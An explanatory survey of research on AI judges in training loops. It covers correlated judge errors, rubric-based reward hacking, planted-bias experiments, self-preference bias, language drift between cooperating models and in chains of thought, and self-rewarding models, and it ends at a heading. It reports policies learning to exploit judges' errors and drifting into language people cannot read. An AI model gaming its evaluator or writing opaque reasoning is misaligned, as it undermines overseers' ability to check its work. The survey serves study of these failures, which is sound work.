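The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best single member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators were worth between 4 and 6 votes on the same measure, so their errors also overlap, but less.

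Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a somewhat better figure of about 3.5 independent votes from ten judges. But they found that the errors of the most accurate frontier judges were even more strongly correlated, including across companies, so the mistakes these judges still make are more likely to be shared.

The causes of these errors are harder to establish. Models learn from much the same text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed one consequence, that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate even with those of specialised decision models, a different kind of judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the human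 raters never wrote down and a reluctance to give top marks as possible reasons, but its data could not separate them.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge more forcefully to recompute each problem and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time, so it had been able to solve these problems all along. Zhou attributes the earlier errors to the policy's answer, which had biased the judge's calculation towards it.

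A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. The judge solved 93% of the problems when it could not see the policy's answer, so that limit is 7%. When told to recompute, the judge had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times the limit, which is strong evidence that it was not answering independently.

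The remedy also worked when used as the training reward. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds, and there was no inflation. The policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed flat, however.

Several conditions made success easier here than in practice. The judge was far better at the task than the policy because Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning. A judge with 93% accuracy could write its own answer key for a developer to train on directly, as in the runs with fixed votes from the original model. Committing to an answer first can also widen a weak judge's gap. On the coding problems, it raised a 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64 points, though it lowered an 8B judge's from 38 to 23. In the Gemma runs, the solving judge could reason in up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the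 improvement may come from extra reasoning.

Like a majority vote, the remedy needs answers that a program can match. All the models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the training used grade-school problems that today's leading models almost never get wrong. The formula applies at any scale, but the experiments did not measure how closely a frontier model would approach the ceiling on problems that are hard for it.

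### Judges that grade against a rubric

For open-ended work, developers often split quality into a weighted list of criteria and have the judge mark each as met or not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models marked the same answers to provide a reference. Compared with that reference, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria before training.

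Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the policy's own judge were rejected by all three reference models. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A judge that errs on one criterion in ten can thus produce gains that are mostly errors, because the policy gains fastest where the judge is wrong. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These shares are lower bounds, because the count misses any wrong credit that even one reference model accepted, and frontier models share blind spots.

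The weak judge made about seven times as many errors of giving undeserved credit as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Roughly a third came from criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Another third came from claims that the judge inferred but the answer never stated, and the rest from answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. Tired human markers make all three kinds of mistake too, but theirs are more random than systematic.

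A stronger judge left the rubric's flaws in place. After training with the strong judge, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while those that judged overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the full list, so Wang, Hao and colleagues introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B against a larger Qwen judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. They tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a dataset of medical conversations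 (HealthBench).

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The step at which this began varied widely.

| Planted preference | Dataset | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
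| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in poor ones. Features associated with good answers become more common as the policy improves, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the part of the reward that tracked real quality suppressed it for more than 400 steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a bias tied to real quality does damage soonest. Six runs on one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern held when they varied the size of the bonus.

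Once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps, except for the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it outright. Hacking also reduced the model's ability. On HealthBench, the copy that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the original model and 47.4 for a copy trained without any planted bias.

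### Which preferences people share

Some features that judges overrate would also sway a person, most clearly length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models ranked one another's answers to 620 real questions from doctors. Doubling an answer's length moved it up by 1.31 places out of eight. Reward models trained on human choices also come to favour long answers, which suggests that people at least partly share the preference.

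Correcting for length can make matters worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on every extra token. The answers became shorter but more confident in tone, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Zhou cites earlier findings that human raters, too, sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Human spot checks would therefore be a weak defence against these two biases unless the checkers verified the facts.

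The planted preferences for certain words, blessings or formats are different because no reader would want them in every answer. The errors in Zhou's arithmetic are also different, at least for a reader who does the calculation. A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to classify.

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than its quality deserves. All eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' study showed it. With names hidden, a judge ranked its own answer on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compares models only with each other.

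*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the bias even on coding tasks where unit tests decide whether each requirement is met. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed requirement as met in its own code as in an unrelated model's, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. In a separate test on following instructions, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

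In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models choose between answers that two benchmark models had scored as equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences, then score one another's picks. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and set aside two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had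 made it. A training loop can avoid that effect by not telling the judge whose text it is reading.

The results fit together if the bias depends largely on wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text in which the judge can easily predict each next word. They compared model verdicts with human ones on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies. Most of the judges they could test favoured predictable replies more strongly than people did, and at equal perplexity most treated their own replies and other models' replies alike. Chae and colleagues see their own result as evidence against this explanation, because each model's picks followed a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. But every sentence in their test came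 from the same list, so no pick was written in a judge's own style.

Perplexity explains only part of the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's choices. It also found that judges favoured English answers over Chinese ones even at equal perplexity.

In a closed loop, every candidate comes from the same policy, so a judge cannot prefer its own text over another model's. It can still prefer predictable wording, because some of the policy's answers are more typical than others, and training on the judge's choices makes the typical ones more common. People also prefer predictable wording, but less strongly. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that, as a language model, it can't see physical objects, and then gives the list. The human voter chose a rival reply that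 simply listed the items, but GPT-4, as judge, chose its own. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave higher marks to summaries whose source articles were easy to predict, while experts' marks showed no such link.

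## How language drifts when models only have to understand each other

Text can become unreadable to people when the reward depends on whether a second model understands it. One model writes a message, another acts on it, and both earn a reward if the action is right, even if nobody else can understand the message. By contrast, a judge that favours predictable wording pulls the policy towards typical text, which people can at least read.

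Suppose the first model sees one of five coloured blocks and sends one word, and the second model has to pick the same block. There are 5! = 120 ways to pair five words with five colours, and each earns the full reward if both models use it. English is one of these pairings. With twenty words and twenty objects, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 pairings, and only one is English.

Developers usually pretrain both models on human text, so the models start out using English. They move away from it because training can reinforce their mistakes. If the first model writes "red" for the orange block and the second happens to pick correctly, the update makes the first more likely to call orange blocks "red" and the second more likely to read "red" as orange. Once both have adjusted, going back to "orange" would lower the reward until they had relearned the word. Researchers use the term *language drift*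 for this gradual departure from human language.

### Grammar, meaning and private agreements

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies drift with a picture game. A speaker model sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener model tries to pick the scene described. The paper distinguishes three kinds of drift.

*Structural drift* damages grammar and fluency. One speaker, which had started as an ordinary captioning model, ended up writing "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many times. A separate language model can detect this by computing how probable each message is as English. In *semantic drift*, a word is used with a different meaning. Another speaker used "tree" to refer to the ground in a grammatical sentence, so the error can be found only by comparing the sentence with the picture. In *pragmatic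 drift*, the sentence is fluent and true, but the listener infers something from it that a person would not.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker model choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the listener model 88%. When training also changed how both models processed images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly, so the two models had attached some further meaning to the sentence. Checking the language could not have caught this, because people had written all the captions.

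The researchers also compared speakers on difficult pairs of similar pictures, where guessing gives 50%.

| Speaker | Success with the model listener trained alongside it | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, game reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no game reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model trained on the game reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |

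The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. The KL penalty restored most of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost human understanding. Pairing the penalised speaker with a listener that was trained on human captions and then frozen raised human success to 75%, still slightly below the rate for the captioning model that had never played the game.

### Negotiators and translators

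Drift had appeared in earlier work on chatbots that practise with each other. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, adding up to 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A model first learned to imitate these dialogues, then practised against a copy of the imitator, with its own score as the reward.

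Lewis and colleagues report that when they updated both models, the models' language drifted away from human language, though they did not measure this effect. They therefore updated only the practising model and kept its partner fixed. After every four updates on the reward, they made one update on human dialogues.

These precautions kept the language mostly fluent, but the model still learned habits that worked better with its training partner than with people. It beat the frozen imitator 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. It reached a deal with people 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitator. A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suspect it had learned from the human dialogues that people rarely keep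 bargaining after such an opening.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift directly with a translation game. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first model gets a higher reward when the second assigns a higher probability to the correct German caption, and the second learns from whatever English it receives. Neither model sees the human English versions of the captions during the game, but the researchers used them to score the first model's English with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

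Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. Training only the second model raised the German score to 22.4, so about three-quarters of the gain required no change to the English. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The German output still described an older man in black looking at the table.

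One trained model used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose human English version contained "child", though no training text connected the two words. A reward for fluent English does little to prevent this kind of semantic drift. Lee and colleagues added such a reward, based on the probability a separate language model assigned to each message, and the English score recovered to 21.6. But that language model did not receive the French caption, so the reward could not detect a plausible sentence with the wrong meaning, and some word swaps remained. A further reward for matching the picture raised the English score to 23.7, and the researchers found no more swaps. The German score also rose, to 27.9, so the models did better at the task when they had to stay closer to English.

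### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift in the same game without pictures or extra human text. Their method borrows from research on how human languages pass from one generation to the next. Learners who hear only a limited number of sentences pick up the regular patterns and lose many of the irregular ones. The training repeats a cycle:

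1. Copy the current French–English model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for 4,000 steps, together with a copy of the English–German model.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of French captions into English.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps, then let the English–German model adjust to the student for 300.

The updated student then starts the next cycle, so human language enters only once, through the pretrained model at the start (the "seed"). The researchers also tried starting each cycle from the pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped rising, presumably because each reset discarded what the model had learned about the task.

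The table compares the method with several alternatives. Its last column shows how often a separate model could pick the right picture out of 20 using only the English message. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| Training | German score | English score | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained models) | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| English–German model only | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
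| Both models, task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Both models, plus practice on human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

In most cycles, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which suggests that the short imitation phase filters out oddities. It doesn't remove their cause, because when the researchers stopped the cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the task score kept rising. Human raters strongly preferred the method's English to that of models trained on the task alone, but the study had too few comparisons to show a difference between the method and training with human translations.

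Lu and colleagues also tested a plain KL penalty, which did worse than task training alone on both the German and the English. They blame the part of the formula that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Minimising the KL divergence from a reference favours outputs that are likely under the reference, but it also favours higher entropy. Suppose the reference gives two sentences 50% each. A policy that always writes the first has a divergence of 0.69 nats, while one that writes each half the time has zero. The penalty therefore pushed the model to vary its wording, which made the drift worse. After the researchers removed the entropy part, the rest of the penalty improved both scores over task training alone, though the model still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

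The choice of reference probably mattered too. The reference was a small language model of English image captions that did not see the French sentence, so it scored any likely caption above an unlikely but correct one. A frozen copy of the policy, the usual anchor today, would give higher probability to plausible translations of that sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence against today's KL penalties, and Lazaridou and colleagues got some benefit from a penalty that compared the speaker with its own pretrained version.

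*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that models that practised on human translations kept good English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. The collapse was reproducible, and giving the human text more weight only delayed it and lowered the task score. At the moment of collapse, the update for the task and the update for the human text began to point in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that these updates conflicted because the human translations came from TED talks while the game used image captions.

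Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its models became worse at predicting translations written by people. The follow-up combined the two methods by giving human text only to the teacher, while the student still only imitated the teacher. This version had no late collapse and the best English score. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but not as well as the models trained on human text throughout. Mixing human text directly into the student's training data was less stable.

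All of these translators were recurrent networks with a few hundred units per layer, far smaller than today's models. Their scores are weak evidence of how fast a modern model would drift, but the argument about equally good codes doesn't depend on model size.

### Reasoning that only the model has to read

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and it is often the only intended reader of that text. Developers commonly reward only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this reward sets no limit on how far the chain of thought can drift from human language, because it never scores that text. Training a model to imitate example texts does set a limit, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language and the training loss grows as the model moves away from them.

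Sullivan and Koller's second theorem shows that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. This result is limited because they measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, as the KL divergence of the model from human language. They assume that human language gives every possible answer some probability, so a model that is almost always right counts as having drifted very far even if it reasons in plain English. They acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the divergence, and that they have not shown how much a given cap lowers reward in practice. In Lee and colleagues' game, staying closer to English raised the task score.

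In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, rewarding correct answers caused more drift than imitation did on tasks that the starting model could not already do. Separate runs from the same model and dataset also developed different language, so a model from one run might struggle to follow the reasoning of a model from another.

### Conversations without any training

Text from models can also become less varied without any weight updates. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked to each other with no topic, task or reward. The study covered ten models. Five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each had three conversations of 1,000 rounds, while most other tests lasted 200 rounds.

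The researchers split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and used an embedding model to turn each block into a vector that represents its meaning. The distance between two blocks is

distance = 1 − cos(e₁, e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are their vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way. When two frontier models rated 200 pairs of blocks for similarity of meaning without seeing the distances, their ratings correlated with the distances at −0.86 and −0.72, so the measure does reflect what the texts are about.

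Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first block was only 0.19, although the conversations kept adding new words. This small distance means the conversations stayed near their starting point, but it doesn't show that they became narrower. A separate count of topics, based on words alone, gives better evidence of narrowing. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and it fell in all 60 versions of the analysis. The Vendi score, which measures how varied the text was within each part of a conversation and here runs from 0.1 to 1, fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

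Kong and colleagues compared the models with people by taking six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and having models discuss them for the same length as the human threads, 20,000 tokens. The human threads moved further from their starting point, with an average distance of 0.51 compared with 0.37 for the models, and were more varied at each stage, with a Vendi score of 0.56 compared with 0.25. Reddit threads have many more participants than the three in the model conversations, but most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. People on Reddit also often answer the original question without reading the other replies, which probably makes the threads more varied than a continuous conversation between people would be.

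None of the thirteen types of intervention reliably broadened the conversations. Mixing different models did not help, and a single model talking to itself also settled down. Making word choice extremely random gave Phi-4 about 36 times the vocabulary, but the average distance from its first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The models also did not converge on a shared language, since a classifier could still identify which model had written a late message, usually with high confidence.

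These results apply only partly to training loops. The models' weights were fixed, so earlier messages affected later ones only by being in the model's input, and each new conversation started without them. Most training loops lack this feedback because the policy answers each prompt separately. The conversations also had no judge to select some messages over others, so the study can't show whether a loop with a judge would come to approve of bad text. The study is more relevant when developers train on long exchanges between models, because such text may be narrow before training starts. Kong and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it.

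One of the interventions did update the weights. Kong and colleagues rewarded Qwen-7B for messages that differed in meaning from its recent messages, from the opening rounds and from what the other speakers said, with a KL penalty (weight 0.1) for diverging from a frozen reference model. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating nonsense, including variations on "next step" in English and Chinese in one run. The nonsense differed between runs, so the measured distance between them rose. The researchers tested only this model and penalty weight, and a stronger penalty might have kept the text readable.

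## What happens when the judge is trained along with the model

A judge that trains along with the policy is like the listener in the picture game, which learned to interpret messages that people could not. A fixed judge, as in Zhou's tests, at least keeps the same errors throughout. A judge that changes may learn to reject the policy's latest tricks or to accept them.

Which of these happens depends largely on the judge's training data. In the earlier example, the policy gets 200 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge accepts 190 of those and 480 of the 800 wrong ones. If developers retrain the judge on its own verdicts, 480 of its 670 examples of a good answer (72%) are wrong. If they label the same answers with an answer key, those 480 become examples of a bad answer, and they are the ones the judge most needs to train on.

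The outcome may also depend on whether the policy and the judge share weights. If one model does both jobs, training it to write also changes how it judges, even without new examples of judging.

### One model that writes and grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B both write answers and judge them. They reasoned that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve, and that a judge inside the policy could improve with it. In the first round, they only trained the model to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model wrote the example grades, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators.

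In each of the next two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer out of five, three times. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, with 3,964 pairs in round two and 6,942 in round three.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
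| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The researchers measured the main gains using GPT-4 as the judge. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and their votes agreed with GPT-4's. To decide when to stop training in each round, they used Claude 2's comparisons of successive versions on 253 validation prompts, so an outside model had some influence on training that otherwise relied on the model's own grades.

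Before the model saw any examples of grading, it ranked 65.1% of answer pairs as people did. Training on grading examples filtered by human rankings raised this by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The test used answers written by people, so it didn't measure how soundly the model judged its own answers, which more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher quality estimates, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their method. They ran only three rounds, in a single setting.

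Their model got no further training as a judge after the first round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added such training without using outside labels. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers, graded them and then compared pairs of its own grading reports to decide which was more accurate. The model was then trained with DPO on the preferred answers in all four rounds and on the preferred reports in the first two.

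The answers improved, as judged by GPT-4. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a version without the judge training. The judging went less well. When two judgements gave the same answer different scores, the model preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices taught it to give higher scores, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

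With most grades close to the maximum, the judge had less room to tell good answers from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last. The researchers attribute the lack of further improvement in round three to growing biases in the judge training, including a preference for whichever report came first. After round two they trained only on answers, so the judge's falling quality did not have four rounds to compound.

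In the limiting case, the judge's only standard is the policy itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this case by setting an answer's reward to the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, so the answers the policy is already most likely to give receive the highest rewards.

### How closely the reward follows the policy

Real judges lie somewhere between that case and full independence. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure where. They compute the reward that the policy's own answers would have produced, for example by a majority vote, and compare it with the reward that the trainer actually used:

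coupling = 1 − average difference between the two rewards.

If the two values are identical on every output, the coupling is 1. If each is always 0 or 1 and they differ on a quarter of the outputs, the coupling is 0.75.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of coupling on arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They built artificial rewards from the true answers so they could change one property at a time. Tighter coupling sped up learning when the policy's most common answer was right, and strengthened the error when it was wrong. Rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than withholding the same amount of reward from right ones, because it makes wrong outputs more likely, while withholding reward only weakens the push towards right ones.

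In a comparison of real methods, rewards from a model acting as judge had lower coupling than majority votes overall, but their coupling could stay high on wrong answers. Judging an answer is therefore partly separate from writing one, but the separation is weakest on wrong answers, where a second opinion would be most useful.

One proposed remedy is to train several different policies at once and reward each from pooled votes. This beat the best self-rewarding baseline by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. But the policies learn from one another's outputs, so they might start making the same errors in longer runs.

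In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on how an evaluator answered questions about the model's solutions. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy improved strongly at first, but in a much longer run it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the task, and the evaluator answered "Yes" to wrong ones. Giving the evaluator true answers for 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse, and 1% was also enough.

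### Writing, judging and repair in one adapter

True rewards don't always prevent drift if the same weights also learn other tasks. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tested a recipe from *SPARK* (2025) on programming, using Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. The recipe trains one model as both policy and judge by reusing the outputs it produced during training. Training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights (about 1% of the total here), while the original model stayed frozen.

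Each iteration had two phases. In the first, the model wrote programs and received a reward for each one based on the share of unit tests it passed, minus a penalty for crashes. A KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from the frozen model. In the second phase, the model learned to pick the better of two of its earlier programs and to repair those that failed. The comparison run had only the first phase. Both runs trained on 311 problems from the MBPP benchmark, and the researchers tested them on 100 other MBPP problems and 164 problems from HumanEval.

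| After five iterations | Original model | Test results only | With judging and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of trained outputs (tokens) | – | about 180 | 95 |
| Training solutions that pass | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Held-out MBPP, one attempt | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |

The second phase came with about 34 times as much drift. From the first iteration to the sixth, the combined run's pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. Over the same period, its average output shrank from 185 tokens to 86 and its HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. A developer who watched only the training score would have seen steady improvement. The run without judging and repair also improved on the training problems, and its gain was slightly larger at the fifth iteration,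 so the extra phase brought no clear benefit even on those problems.

The combined run had a stronger KL penalty than the other run, with a weight of 0.03 rather than 0.02, but the formula for its second phase contains no KL term, so the penalty could pull the adapter back only during the first phase. In a shorter preliminary study, a smaller second-phase update together with a stronger penalty cut the drift from 0.094 to 0.014. Batjargal and Tomuro blame the mixture of tasks. A comparison needs one letter, while a repair needs a whole program written for a different kind of prompt, so the shared weights end up as a compromise that suits neither task.

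This is weak evidence about judging in particular. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison, and judging a single program had no weight. Some repair targets came from the benchmark's own solutions, which the model had not written. The combined run also made more updates, and no control run made the same number. Each condition had only one random seed, and the HumanEval gap is about four problems, well within the variation expected between seeds. The differences in drift and length are much larger, but one seed can't show how much they vary. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest, but did not test, giving each job its own adapter.

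### Judges that get fresh labels

In RLHF, developers can collect human preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and then train the policy again. The reward model's new training data then includes examples of the policy's latest ways of exploiting it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, this model labelled 1,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train a 70-million-parameter reward model, which they used to train the policy. They could then compare the two models' scores for the policy, and the difference is a version of the judge–truth gap.

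The gap shrank each round, though most methods improved little after the third, and some exploitation remained under every setting. In the first round, the large model's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point (measured over whole answers). By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still scored above zero at that distance. Training the small reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest ones.

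The starting policy also mattered, and going back to the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score failed to rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to shrinking variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves few distinct outputs to select from in later training. Retraining the judge doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier version of the judge.

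The setup is favourable in that the model standing in for people gave consistent labels at every stage, whereas real annotators tire and may share the policy's preference for long or confident answers. The result shows that a small judge can keep catching up with a stable standard, at least when the policy has 410 million parameters.

A checking program can also supply the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model for mathematics while the policy was learning. About 96% of the answers accepted by a simple program that compares final answers were correct, but the program recognised only 63% of all correct answers. The researchers therefore used the accepted answers as good examples and had another model turn them into wrong ones, which the program checked. The reward model was also given the true answer to each problem. This reduced reward hacking compared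 with a fixed reward model, but the average gain in accuracy for a small Qwen model was only 0.54%.

### Critics that adapt to the writer

For creative writing and long research reports, which have no answer key, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used a larger model as the stable standard in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They started with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a policy and a critic, and trained them separately. The policy wrote a draft, the critic wrote four alternative critiques, and the policy revised the draft in response to each one.

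A frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each revision together with its draft and critique. For a high score, the critique had to name a real weakness, and the revision had to follow the critique and improve on the draft in that respect. The critic trained on these scores. DPO then trained the policy to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts, and the cycle ran three times.

On WritingBench, a writing test judged by another model, the policy's score rose from 72.33 to 76.72 when the critic was updated as the policy changed. With the same total amount of training data, a critic trained once against the original policy and then frozen raised it to 75.96, 0.76 points lower. Three students also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing their source. By majority vote, they preferred the policy trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the one trained with the frozen critic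 on 5, with 8 ties and one prompt without a majority.

The critiques helped only when they were written for the draft being revised. Revision by the untrained policy raised the score by 2.78 points with a critique of that draft, 0.97 points with no critique, and 0.55 points with a critique of a different draft. The critic is therefore unlikely to have found an all-purpose phrase that the large judge rewarded.

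Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, and it chose the same best candidate as the training judge for 89.5% of prompts. Two large models could make the same mistake, so the students' votes are better evidence that quality improved. The loop still contains a fixed judge, which the model might learn to exploit in a longer run.

### Prover–verifier games

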